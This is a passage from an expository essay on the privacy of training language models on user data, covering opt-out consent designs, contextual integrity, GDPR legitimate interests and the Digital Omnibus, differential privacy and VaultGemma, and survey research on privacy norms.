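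Before August 2025, Anthropic trained on chats only if users had turned the setting on, according to Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents the change to an opt-out model as "giving users the choice". New users choose when they sign up, and existing users saw a pop-up. ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*, a notice from India's institute of chartered accountants, describes a prominent "Accept" button above a smaller switch already set to "On". Users could postpone the decision but eventually had to make it to keep using Claude. ICAI gives the deadline as September 28, 2025, while Anthropic's announcement now gives October 8.

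Users lost little by refusing. They kept the service, and Anthropic kept their chats for 30 days instead of up to five years. Users can also change the setting later, and Anthropic won't use a deleted chat for future training. But the pop-up's design weakened the consent, because a user who pressed the obvious button accepted the new terms and the training together. PPC Land, a trade news site, notes that pre-ticked boxes and bundled agreements don't count as consent under the GDPR. Unlike an ordinary opt-out, the pop-up required a response, but it made agreeing easier than refusing.

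OpenAI's users can chat without ever seeing the training switch, labeled "Improve the model for everyone". The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), a critical blog post, reports that turning it off doesn't affect data already used. It also describes users' complaints that the switch had turned itself back on, though OpenAI says it honors opt-outs. Both OpenAI and Anthropic exclude business customers' data from training by default, while ordinary users must find the setting in a menu to get the same protection.

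A company could also change its terms quietly and treat continued use as agreement. The US Federal Trade Commission warned in 2024 that doing this to obtain data for AI could be unfair or deceptive. On the consent view, such a change gives the company no permission, because people can't agree to something they don't know about. An opt-out that few users notice has much the same problem.

### One transmission principle among many

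Nissenbaum has a more basic objection to using consent as the test than these design faults. Consent is one of many transmission principles, and the context determines which one should govern a flow. Consent isn't always necessary. A doctor may report a contagious disease against the patient's wishes, and a tax authority can require people to declare their income without their consent.

Consent is also not always enough. The secret ballot prevents voters from proving to an employer how they voted, even if they are willing, because if some voters could supply proof, employers could demand it from the rest. Similarly, an employer who may not ask about religion in an interview may not ask even a candidate who is happy to answer. In both cases, accepting one person's consent would weaken a protection that others depend on. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* includes among its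 criteria for valid consent that the norms of the social system don't prohibit it.

A hospital training a model for its own doctors might therefore not need to ask each patient for consent. A developer that got the patient's consent could still do wrong by releasing a model that gives the diagnosis to an employer or reveals the sister's seizures. Consent can't settle either case, because the right answer depends on who receives the information and what health care is for.

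### Overriding a person who objects

The consent view has a good reply. If the norms of health care come to permit training on patients' messages and one patient objects, the decision procedure ends the analysis before anyone considers the objection, because the flow conforms to the norms. Other people's expectations then decide what happens to the patient's information. This is worrying because concealing a diagnosis from a patient was once an entrenched norm, and the demand for consent helped to overturn it.

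Nissenbaum can correctly answer that autonomy is among the values in the moral assessment, and that a context's norms may include a right to refuse. But the patient's refusal is then one consideration among several, whereas under the consent view it is decisive. Hardly anyone thinks refusal should be decisive when a disease is contagious, so the disagreement is about how strong a reason a developer needs to override a refusal.

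Commercial developers usually have only weak reasons to override a refusal, since leaving out one message among trillions of words takes almost nothing away from a model. Refusals become a significant loss to the developer only when many people refuse, and then they are evidence that the practice doesn't match what people consider appropriate. They could also make the data less representative, as Treiman and colleagues warn, but a developer can look for willing contributors to fill the gaps. It therefore seems reasonable to honor refusals in most cases, even if prior consent isn't always necessary. *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), a guide from the American digital rights group EFF, similarly holds that people should always be able to opt out.

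### Legitimate interests

European law permits some training without consent. Consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data under the GDPR, and AI developers often rely on another, called legitimate interests. This ground applies only when the developer has a lawful interest, the use is necessary for that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh the developer's interest.

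The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, explained how the test applies to AI models in Opinion 28/2024. It adopted the opinion in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. The Board accepted that developers may be able to rely on legitimate interests but required a case-by-case assessment. Much depends on what people could reasonably expect, so regulators should consider whether the data was public, people's relationship with the developer, the context in which the data was collected and what the model might later do. Mentioning training in a privacy policy doesn't by itself make people expect it.

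This balancing test is closer to contextual integrity than to consent, because the source and setting of the data affect the result. It differs from contextual integrity in asking what people expect, and companies can change those expectations over time by making a practice familiar. People also have a right to object, but only on grounds relating to their own situation, and the company can continue if it has compelling reasons. The Board suggested an unconditional opt-out as one safeguard that could help a developer pass the test.

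The patient's message also contains health data, which the GDPR generally prohibits using unless a special exception applies, such as explicit consent. A developer therefore can't rely on legitimate interests alone.

### When a model counts as anonymous

The same opinion addresses whether a finished model is itself personal data. Developers would like the answer to be no, because the GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information. The Board rejected the idea that models are always anonymous. For a model to qualify, two likelihoods must be insignificant:

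- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model
- that someone could obtain such data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident.

The assessment must consider all means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The Board gave no numerical threshold, but named several attacks that developers should test against, including membership inference and the reproduction of training data.

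The medical model that Ronaghi and colleagues built would almost certainly fail the test, since the details in an appointment reminder were enough to extract text from a patient's notes. A large general model might also fail, even if it revealed nothing about the patient, because the test covers everyone in the training data and such models reproduce some people's contact details.

If a developer trains a model unlawfully but the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its later operation, although regulators can still act against the original training. Under contextual integrity, anonymity would not be the deciding factor, since people can object to how a developer got their data even if nobody can extract it from the model.

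### Meta in Cologne

The best-known court case on legitimate interests dates from May 2025, when Meta was about to train AI on the public posts of its adult users in the EU. A German consumer organization asked the Cologne Higher Regional Court for an injunction, and the court refused on May 23, four days before training began. It found that Meta had a legitimate purpose, that training needed large amounts of data that nobody could reliably anonymize, and that Meta's interest outweighed those of the people whose data it would use. The posts were already public and visible to search engines, Meta was removing direct identifiers such as names and email addresses, and users could object or make their posts private. The court recognized that the posts would include sensitive data and information about third parties, but didn't consider this decisive.

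The ruling was provisional because it came in urgent proceedings. Its emphasis on public posts is open to the objection Nissenbaum makes to the defence of surveillance in public. Someone who posted about epilepsy years ago accepted that strangers might read the post, but could hardly have anticipated that Meta would use it to build a chatbot.

The ruling also depends on users knowing that they can object. In a survey of 1,000 German Meta users the following month, PPC Land reports, 61% of Facebook users couldn't recall the email about training and 60% of Instagram users couldn't recall the notification. The privacy group noyb, which opposes Meta's training, commissioned the survey, and people forget emails they have seen. But if even half of the users who couldn't recall the message never noticed it, Meta can infer little from their silence about whether they object.

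### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may now write this ground for training into the GDPR itself. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a new article, 88c, that would have expressly recognized legitimate interests as a ground for developing and operating AI. It was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would simplify several digital laws. The member states, which the Council represents, initially opposed the article, Agence Europe (2026) reported in April, although the EU's data protection bodies had supported it with added safeguards. By September, the Council's draft mentioned the idea, but only in a recital, an explanatory passage without the force of an article. IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) complained that this didn't give businesses the certainty they needed.

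On October 21, 2026, the Council agreed on a position that restores the rule as Article 88 bis. It isn't law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, after which the institutions must negotiate a final text. In early October, the camps in Parliament were still far apart, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026).

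Observers disagree about how much the article would change. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls it "digital expropriation" and argues that companies' interests would automatically prevail, even over those of people who were never their customers. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German trade report, says the balancing test and the right to object would remain. On that reading, noyb overstates the change, and developers can already use legitimate interests to train on data about people who aren't their customers. But noyb has a point about the safeguards, since the right to object isn't new. A law that names AI training as a legitimate interest would also settle the first part of the test and could encourage regulators to favor developers in the rest.

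The Council's text also says that pseudonymized data wouldn't count as personal for a recipient who can't identify the people it describes. This safeguard is weaker than it looks, because a developer with a capable model may be able to identify people who the data's supplier thought couldn't be identified.

For health data and other sensitive information, the Council proposes a narrower exception that covers only data included in training sets incidentally. A developer that finds such data must delete it or, where that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. A stray mention of epilepsy in a general web crawl could qualify. A developer that deliberately copied the patient's epilepsy forum would struggle to show that the diagnoses were included incidentally.

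## Differential privacy as the test for training use

Differential privacy limits what a finished model can reveal about a patient's message. A developer that uses it trains the model so that the result would probably have been much the same without the message. The patient's consent or a regulator's balancing test may settle whether the developer can use the message, but neither limits what the model can reveal. Differential privacy suggests a test that needs neither the patient's agreement nor a study of norms. On this view, training is acceptable if no one person's data makes much difference to the model.

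### The definition

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006, originally for statistical databases. A randomized algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the following holds for every pair of data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

- **M** is the training procedure, which takes in a data set and returns a model. It must involve chance, so that the same data can produce different models.
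- **D** and **D′** are the data set with the patient's message and the same data set without it. The inequality must also hold with the two swapped.
- **S** is any group of results that someone might care about, such as all the models that would complete a sentence about the patient with the word "epilepsy".
- **ε** (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. If ε and δ are both zero, the probabilities are equal and the model learns nothing from the data.
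- **δ** (delta) is a small allowance for results that break the ratio. It has to be tiny, because an algorithm that published one record at random out of a million would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.000001.

The guarantee of differential privacy doesn't depend on what an attacker already knows or which attack they try. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) mentions two other useful properties. Further calculations on the model can't weaken the guarantee, as long as they don't use the original data. When someone runs several private computations on the same data, the privacy losses add up, and the total can be tracked.

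### What ε = 2 allows

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a developer trained on the patient's message. The odds are 1 to 99. If we ignore δ, examining the model can multiply these odds by at most e^ε. With ε = 2:

(1/99) × e² ≈ 0.0101 × 7.39 ≈ 0.075

Odds of 0.075 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 6.9%. No attack can justify more confidence than that, so the guarantee sets an upper limit on membership inference.

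The limit on the odds rises quickly if the same secret appears in several records. To compare a data set containing ten such records with one containing none, we apply the inequality ten times, once for each record removed, and the limit becomes (e²)¹⁰ = e²⁰.

| Records that carry the secret | Most the odds can grow, at ε = 2 | Highest justified belief, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | e² ≈ 7.4 times | 6.9% |
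| 2 | e⁴ ≈ 55 times | 35.5% |
| 4 | e⁸ ≈ 2,981 times | 96.8% |
| 10 | e²⁰ ≈ 485 million times | Over 99.9999% |

With ten records, the guarantee still formally holds but rules out almost nothing. The table also shows that the scale of ε can be misleading. One record at ε = 8 has the same ceiling as four records at ε = 2, so a developer that moves from ε = 2 to ε = 8 gives up nearly all of the formal protection.

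### How private training works

A gradient is the list of changes to the weights that would reduce the model's error on a piece of text. The standard method of private training, DP-SGD, alters the way ordinary training uses gradients, in several steps:

1. The software picks a batch at random, giving every record the same small chance of being in it.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each record. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit, the software shrinks it to that limit, which is called clipping. An unusual message might produce a gradient of length 40, but with a limit of 1 it can't push the weights any harder than a dull message can.
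3. It adds the clipped gradients together, adds random noise to every entry, and updates the weights with the average.
4. A separate program, the privacy accountant, works out the total ε for all the updates.

Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, write the second and third steps as one formula:

private gradient = (1/B) Σ cᵢgᵢ + (σ/B) · N(0, I)

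Here B is the batch size, gᵢ is the gradient for record i, cᵢ is the factor that shrinks it, N(0, I) is random noise from a bell curve, and σ sets the amount of noise.

The noise added to each update is far larger than any one record's gradient. Google's VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights, used a σ of about 0.61. If each record's gradient has a length of at most 1, the noise in a single update has a length of roughly 0.61 × √1,000,000,000, or about 19,000. The model still learns because patterns shared by many records reinforce each other, while random noise tends to cancel out over many updates. This is why private training needs very large batches, which in VaultGemma's case contained about 518,000 passages each.

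Google repeated the update 100,000 times. Adding up the worst-case privacy loss from every update would give an ε too large to be useful. Privacy accounting gives a much lower bound on the total because each passage is absent from most batches and the noise in each update is independent.

Clipping alone isn't a substitute for the whole method. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned four small models on data that included email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated between 1 and 50 times. Clipping without noise often delayed when a model began to reveal them. But at 50 repetitions, a clipped version of Llama 3.2 revealed all of them, and a clipped version of Gemma 3 revealed more than the unclipped version (83.3% against 61.7%).

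### What counts as one record

The definition protects "one record", and the developer decides what a record is. For VaultGemma, it is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. According to the technical report *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025), Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. A sequence could therefore contain part of a long forum thread, or posts by several unrelated people. Google's sampling could also include the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three for most sources. The guarantee treats each copy as a separate record, so for a passage that appears seven times, the limit on the odds is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million.

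According to *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), the model essentially doesn't learn a fact that appears in only one sequence, but it can generally supply one that appears in many. A patient who mentioned epilepsy once is therefore well protected, while one who has written about it every week for ten years has almost no formal guarantee.

A developer can choose a larger unit, but each choice leaves a gap.

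| Protected unit | What it covers | How the patient's epilepsy could still come out |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | One stretch of text | The patient mentions it in other passages |
| Document | One file or forum thread | The patient mentions it in other documents |
| Person | Everything one user wrote | A sister writes about it |
| Company | Everything one hospital supplied | Another hospital has treated the patient |

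Sinha and McKenna say that it would be better to protect all of a user's data as a unit wherever the data clearly maps to users. A chatbot company can do this, since every conversation belongs to an account. It is much harder with text from the web, where nobody knows which posts share an author. Even if authorship were known, protecting everything a person wrote wouldn't cover what others wrote about them. As Brown and colleagues argued, a secret in language has no clear boundaries, so no unit is certain to contain all of it. If a company's secret is spread over thousands of messages by hundreds of employees, even protecting each employee's data isn't enough.

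Protecting a larger unit also requires more severe clipping or more noise, because one person's messages can influence a model more than one passage can. If the unit is a hospital and only twenty hospitals contribute, the noise needed to hide any one of them may hide everything useful in the data. At the other extreme, some methods protect single tokens. Sadia, Chen and Roy Chowdhury (2026) object in *PIMENTO* that a token no longer corresponds to an individual, whose information may be scattered across many sentences and documents.

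In practice, differentially private training can protect repeated secrets better than its formal guarantee implies. Noor and colleagues used ε = 5 with each training example as the unit. For a phone number repeated 50 times, the formal limit on the odds is e²⁵⁰, which is too high to offer any protection. Yet none of the four models revealed any of the repeated details in 9,600 trials. After ordinary training, one of them had revealed 88.1% of the details that appeared ten times. Results differed little between ε = 3, 5 and 8. These findings are encouraging, but they come from small models and fairly simple attacks. A developer that relies on them is also trusting tests again, and the main attraction of differential privacy was that it didn't depend on tests.

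### VaultGemma and its successors

Google released VaultGemma in September 2025 and described it as the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence. The VaultGemma Team ran the discoverable extraction test on about a million training passages, and the model never completed one exactly or approximately. Every earlier Gemma model had completed some of the passages it was tested on.

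The model is much less capable than an ordinary one of the same size. The table compares its scores on three standard tests with those of Gemma 3 1B, which Google trained without differential privacy, and GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
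| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Some of the gap comes from Gemma 3's newer design and training recipe rather than from privacy. But we would expect the guarantee to lower the score on general knowledge, because private training suppresses any fact that appears in only one passage, whether it is a patient's diagnosis or the capital of a small country.

A privately trained model may also make false statements about what it failed to learn. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) further trained a 6-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, including 124 on recent AI topics, and asked it to write about those topics. An automated checker judged 37.7% of its claims correct after ordinary training, 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. The model had scored 32.9% before the extra training,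 so at ε = 8 it seems to have learned nothing useful about these topics. Human reviewers of a small sample also found more unsupported claims from the private version. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that noise makes the model spread its predictions over more possible words, including wrong ones.

VaultGemma doesn't seem to have a larger public successor yet. Ramesh and colleagues still used it as their example of a privately pre-trained model in September 2026, and Noor and colleagues did the same in November. Wang and colleagues are working on ways to tune a small private model and transfer the settings to a larger one, but the largest language model in their experiments is GPT-2.

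Progress has been faster in fine-tuning, the later stage of training. According to *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for private training, the company has privately fine-tuned models with several billion parameters. In a conference talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) presents the same software as a way for businesses to train on their own data. The loss of accuracy varies a great deal between models. Noor and colleagues measured how accurately models identify whether one sentence follows from another, a task on which guessing scores about 33%. With ε = 5, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 73.8% for Gemma 2, but from 78.8% to 47.4% for Llama 3.2.

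When a developer calls a model "private", we need to know which data the guarantee covers. The VaultGemma Team warns that private fine-tuning can give a false sense of security, because the model may already have memorized personal details in pre-training. Private pre-training also doesn't protect data used in later fine-tuning. VaultGemma was pre-trained with differential privacy, but when Noor and colleagues fine-tuned it without that protection, it revealed 45.8% of the details that appeared 50 times in the fine-tuning data.

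### Data the developer should not have

The usual form of differential privacy assumes that a trusted organization holds everyone's raw data and publishes only differentially private results. The guarantee therefore doesn't restrict how the developer obtained the patient's message, which employees may read it or how long the company keeps it. A developer could train on stolen medical records with ε = 0.1 and still truthfully claim a strong privacy guarantee.

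In the local model of differential privacy, which requires less trust, people add noise to their own data before sending it. This works for a yes-or-no answer or a number but works badly for text, because noise strong enough to protect a message also tends to destroy its meaning. Sadia and colleagues report that local methods produce coherent text only with settings too weak to give meaningful protection. For now, a patient who wants a useful reply from a chatbot has to let the company see the message.

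Bailie and Gong (2025) make a broader version of this point in *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context*. The Five Safes is a checklist that national statistical offices use before sharing data. It covers the people who will use the data, their projects, the setting in which they work, the data itself and the outputs. Bailie and Gong argue that differential privacy measures parts of the data and output criteria but does not address the people, projects or setting. Its assessment of the data is also incomplete, because it treats two data sets with the same mathematical structure identically, even if one lists patients with a stigmatized disease and the other lists the milk preferences of coffee shop customers.

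They still think the method matters. An office that publishes only heavily protected results can be less strict about who sees them, and it can release detailed data to a few vetted researchers in a secure room. Similarly, a hospital that keeps a model for its own doctors may need less noise than one that puts the model online, provided it actually controls access.

### Smoking and cancer

The standard example of what differential privacy permits is a medical study showing that smoking causes cancer. An insurer reads the study and raises the premiums of a man it knows to be a smoker. The study has harmed him financially, but by the standard of differential privacy it has not violated his privacy, because it would have reached the same conclusion without his record.

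This seems right for the smoking study. If learning a general truth about smokers violated the privacy of every smoker, medical research would be impossible. The man who stayed out of the study pays the same higher premium, and it would be strange to say that researchers had invaded the privacy of someone whose data they never had.

The example is less convincing as a general rule. A retailer that looks for pregnant customers, as Target did, could train its model with differential privacy, since no single customer's record would matter much to the model. Mathematically, the retailer's case is the same as the smoking study. Contextual integrity separates the two by looking at who receives the conclusions about individuals and how those conclusions are used.

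The guarantee also applies to each person separately. A company can truthfully tell each customer that adding her record makes almost no difference to the model. But the records together make the model possible, and the customers might all refuse if they could decide as a group.

### Letting the context guide ε

Someone also has to choose ε. Benthall and Cummings (2024) report in *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* that early theoretical work suggested values such as 0.1 or 0.01, that more recent practitioners prefer 1 to 8, and that Apple faced a backlash when people suspected it of using 42. Researchers widely agree that the choice should depend on the context, but the mathematics doesn't specify how.

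Benthall and Cummings propose to get that guidance from contextual integrity. They add a sixth element, the transmission property, to the norms of information flow. It describes what an algorithm does to the information on the way, such as "with Gaussian noise of mean 0 and variance 1" or "with no privacy technology". This differs from a transmission principle, which is a social condition such as consent. The addition also lets the theory describe flows that concern many people at once and convey only approximate information, as a trained model does.

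Their example is the US census. The Census Bureau must publish population counts for small areas so that states can redraw electoral districts, but the law forbids it from publishing anything that identifies an individual. Until 2020, the Bureau protected people by swapping some of their details between records before producing the counts. It then changed to differential privacy, partly because its own researchers had found that most Americans could still be re-identified after swapping. The two methods look the same under the original five parameters, since the sender, recipients, subjects, information type and legal conditions don't change. Adding the transmission property lets an evaluator compare them.

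The census also shows how a context can set both an upper and a lower limit on ε. If ε is very large, people may be identifiable, which breaks the confidentiality norm. If ε is close to zero, the counts are too inaccurate for drawing districts, which defeats the purpose of publishing them. An acceptable value has to lie somewhere between, but Benthall and Cummings don't say where. They stress that their framework gives experts a language for deciding whether a flow is appropriate, but that experts still have to make the decision.

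A hospital could use the same approach. Its doctors could test models trained with different values of ε and reject those that make dangerous mistakes about drugs, a real concern given what Ramesh and colleagues found. The norms of medical confidentiality would set the upper limit on ε. If no value satisfied both requirements, the hospital shouldn't release a model trained on those records. The method is much less useful for a general-purpose chatbot because, without a definite purpose, nobody can say how accurate the model needs to be, so the context sets at most one of the two limits.

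Benthall and Cummings acknowledge that many people don't understand what differential privacy does, so society has not yet developed firm expectations about it. An evaluator won't find an established norm about the right ε for medical text.

### A system that enforces both

PIMENTO, Sadia and colleagues' software, combines the two approaches to answer statistical questions about collections of private documents. In their main example, someone asks how many of a hospital's patients had worsening symptoms after starting a new HIV drug. The answer may be appropriate for a researcher on an approved HIV study, but not for a budget analyst. Even the researcher shouldn't get an exact count if it could reveal whether a particular patient is included.

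The system first turns the documents into a database. A language model translates the hospital's written privacy policy into database rules, which people can inspect before the hospital uses them. When someone asks a question, ordinary software applies the rules to find the records that person may see. The system can then release permitted information exactly, release a noisy count, or combine the two.

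For the combination, Sadia and colleagues define contextual differential privacy. Ordinary differential privacy compares any two databases that differ in one record. The contextual version makes the comparison only if both databases contain the same information that the person asking is already allowed to see:

D ~c D′ if D ~ D′ and A_c(D) = A_c(D′)

Here ~ means "differs in one record" and A_c(D) is the information that the policy permits in context c. Suppose removing the first, second or third of three patients would change an answer by 10, 6 or 2 respectively. If a doctor may already see the first two patients' records, the noise has to hide only the third patient's removal, which changes the answer by 2 rather than 10. This reduction in noise can disappear if adding a new patient could change the answer by more than 2.

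Sadia and colleagues' test policies didn't naturally produce the conditions in which the contextual version helps, so they artificially authorized 90% of the main records in three test collections. The contextual version then needed 11% to 56% less noise. The enforcement results are more impressive. A language model given the policy and told to follow it revealed prohibited information in 18.0% to 52.3% of its responses, compared with 0% to 2.1% for PIMENTO, whose leaks all came from mistakes in translating the policy.

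PIMENTO is the most concrete sign so far that the two theories can work together, but it answers questions about documents and doesn't train models on them. It also relies on the hospital to supply a good policy. Sadia and colleagues say their guarantees cover adherence to the policy, not whether the policy is ethically appropriate.

### Can a guarantee make a flow appropriate?

The strongest claim for differential privacy is that it can make an otherwise inappropriate flow appropriate. According to this argument, people object to a flow because it would reveal information about them to someone who shouldn't have it. If the guarantee is strong and the privacy unit is suitable, nobody can learn much about any individual from the model, so the objection no longer applies.

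Differential privacy is sometimes the right test for training use. The Census Bureau would break the law if it published everyone's answers, but it may publish noisy counts based on them. Because of the noise, recipients get facts about neighborhoods rather than households, and facts about neighborhoods have always been suitable for publication. A hospital that wants to share a model with other hospitals could make a similar case. If the only objection is that the model might repeat patients' notes, a strong differential privacy guarantee that covers each patient's whole record resolves it.

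The argument fails when people object to something other than what the model reveals about them. Suppose an employer obtains its workers' medical records and uses differential privacy to train a model that predicts which job applicants will develop epilepsy. The model may reveal nothing about any worker in the training data. The employer still had no right to the records, and it uses the model to learn about applicants' health. Reducing ε from 2 to 0.1 would address neither objection.

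PIMENTO has a smaller version of the same problem. One of its settings gives a person exact answers about records they are allowed to see and a noisy count for the rest. That suits a doctor comparing their own patients with the whole hospital. The policy bars the budget analyst from HIV information, so the setting would be appropriate for the analyst only if the policy was meant to protect individual patients. If the hospital also wanted to keep budget decisions from depending on how many patients have HIV, a noisy count would defeat that purpose almost as much as an exact one.

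A flow can also be appropriate without a differential privacy guarantee. Bailie and Gong point out that the Census Bureau publishes each state's total population exactly, because the Constitution requires a count for dividing up seats in Congress. Similarly, a doctor who refers a patient to a neurologist shouldn't add noise to the diagnosis.

Differential privacy is therefore better treated as one fact about a flow than as the test for it. It is important because it can answer the objection that a model will expose someone, and more reliably than filtering or unlearning. It also limits the side effects that Borkar and colleagues observed, since adding or removing one person's data can't greatly change what the model reveals about anyone else.

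The guarantee also weakens a developer's case for ignoring people who refuse. If the model would be almost the same without the patient's message, the developer has no strong reason to keep it, even though the developer might use the same fact to argue that the patient has no reason to object.

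## Finding the norm: what surveys and experiments show

A hospital that uses medical confidentiality to set its limit on ε has to know what patients and doctors regard as a breach. An evaluator judging a developer needs the same kind of knowledge. Model training may be too recent to have settled norms, so researchers ask people what they would find appropriate.

### The factorial vignette

Their usual method is the factorial vignette, a short scenario with several blanks that a computer fills at random. One respondent reads that a hospital received the patient's message for research, with the name removed. Another reads that an insurer received it for advertising, with the name left in. Each respondent rates several such scenarios for appropriateness, and the researchers fit a model of roughly this form:

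rating = baseline + effect of recipient + effect of purpose + … + respondent's own leaning + chance

Because the computer fills each blank independently, hospitals and insurers appear equally often with every purpose and every kind of respondent. If the hospital scenarios score higher on average, the recipient is probably the reason. The term for each respondent's leaning accounts for people who rate everything high or low.

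The method suits contextual integrity because the blanks can match the theory's parameters. *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (2016) describes an early attempt to use it in education. A script combined teachers, students, grades and conditions such as consent into questions about classrooms, and the researchers threw out combinations that clearly made no sense. About 32 online workers answered each question. The researchers wanted to turn the norms people approved into rules that software could check for consistency.

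### Three hundred ChatGPT users

The vignette study closest to the patient's case is by Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. They surveyed 300 people in the United States who used ChatGPT at least monthly. Each rated 30 scenarios from 0 to 100, once for appropriateness and once for concern. In every scenario, someone had shared the respondent's ChatGPT conversations with an outside party. Seven factors varied:

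- the recipient, such as a hospital, an insurer or a big technology company
- the recipient's location (the United States, the European Union or China)
- the purpose, with "training future AI models" among eight options
- the topic of the conversations
- whether anyone had asked for the user's consent, only informed the user, or done neither
- whether the conversations were anonymized
- whether software had removed personally identifying information.

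The average rating for appropriateness was 37.6, well below the midpoint. The table shows how much some of the changes moved it.

| Change to the scenario | Effect on appropriateness (points out of 100) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| User not informed, rather than asked for consent | −4.15 | 0.76 |
| Identifying information left in, rather than removed | −2.03 | 0.59 |
| Not anonymized, rather than anonymized | −1.36 | 0.58 |
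| User informed but not asked, rather than asked for consent | −0.37 | 0.71 |
| Big technology company, rather than a hospital | +1.28 | 1.07 |
| Insurance company, rather than a hospital | +0.32 | 1.12 |
| Training future AI models, rather than improving users' experience | −0.38 | 1.16 |
| Personalizing advertising, rather than improving users' experience | −0.71 | 1.17 |

Only the first three effects are statistically detectable. Tran and colleagues had expected people to object more to an insurer or a technology company than to a hospital, but found no difference. They conclude that users apply the same baseline expectations to all chatbot data and care more about procedural safeguards than about who receives it.

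Even the detected effects are small. Removing all three protections lowers the appropriateness rating by about 7.5 points, from a baseline of 41.4. In the baseline scenario, a hospital in the United States has the user's consent and receives anonymized conversations without identifying details. The average respondent rated this sharing below the midpoint of the scale despite the user's consent.

Tran and colleagues also emphasize the value of asking people in advance, but their figures offer more support for simply informing them. Respondents rated scenarios in which the user was only informed almost as highly as those in which the user consented. This result is little help to a developer whose notice goes unread, because the users in those scenarios knew about the collection.

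### Where recipient, purpose and data type mattered

Other vignette studies have found much larger effects of context. *Understanding contextual expectations for sharing wearables' data* (Bourgeus, Vandercruysse and Verhulst, 2024) surveyed 500 people in Flanders about devices such as smartwatches. Every respondent rated the same 18 scenarios on a seven-point scale. The scenarios combined three types of information (location, weight and risk of heart disease), three purposes, and two senders (the user, who decided to share, or the application, which shared automatically).

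The purpose of sharing affected ratings most. When the application shared someone's risk of heart disease, the average rating on a seven-point scale was 3.10 for targeted advertising, 4.29 for developing new functions and 4.73 for scientific research. The gap between advertising and research equals about 27 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Letting the user decide whether to share raised ratings by only 0.2 to 0.4 points on the original scale.

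Developing new functions is the purpose closest to model training. Its ratings ranged from 3.58 to 4.55 on a scale where 4 is neutral, so people in this survey were roughly neutral about a company using their data to improve its product. However, the phrase "new functionalities" may not have made them think of a model that generates text for strangers.

Gerdon (2024), in *Attitudes on Data Use for Public Benefit*, compared Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom. In the first round (December 2022), 1,682 people each rated four scenarios in which researchers or public agencies used data for research or public planning. The type of data had the strongest effect on their ratings. Respondents in Germany and Spain were most willing to accept the use of health data, then household energy data, then location data. British respondents rated health and energy data about equally.

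This order makes sense under contextual integrity, because studying diseases is a familiar use of health data. It would be surprising if privacy depended on how sensitive information is, since a diagnosis is usually more sensitive than a dishwasher's electricity use. In the wearables study, people similarly found it more acceptable to share heart risk than location. Neither result shows that people would accept a patient's diagnosis in a general chatbot's training data.

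The recipient mattered less in Gerdon's study, and its effect varied between countries. Respondents in Spain and Germany slightly preferred university researchers to company researchers. In Spain and the United Kingdom, the effect also depended on the data, and companies tended to be less acceptable for health data than for energy data. Opt-in and opt-out scored about the same overall, and review by an independent ethics board scored somewhat lower than opt-in. All the scenarios assumed that people knew about the use, and both Gerdon and Tran's team found that the exact form of choice made little difference once people knew.

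In an older study, Kirsten Martin and Nissenbaum found that how much the type of information mattered depended heavily on who received it and how they used it, according to an abstract reposted by beSpacific. Monteiro and colleagues' participants also cared a good deal about who would use an inference.

### Explaining the disagreement

A small survey can miss even a large effect, so failing to detect one doesn't show that there is none. For model training, Tran and colleagues estimated an effect of −0.38 with a standard error of 1.16, which gives a 95% interval of about −2.7 to +1.9. An average effect anywhere near the 27 points in the wearables study would have been obvious, so sample size can't explain the difference.

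Inattention might explain why only three factors had detectable effects. Tran and colleagues tested a rule that respondents spend at least five seconds on each scenario, but dropped it because the survey took notably longer and respondents liked it less. The rule could delay only people who would have answered faster, so some respondents would otherwise have spent less than five seconds on a scenario. The three factors also filled the last three sentences of each scenario, where someone skimming 30 similar paragraphs might look for the differences. The final survey did exclude people who finished in under nine minutes. The wearables scenarios had only three changing parts, and respondents to that survey faced an attention check halfway through.

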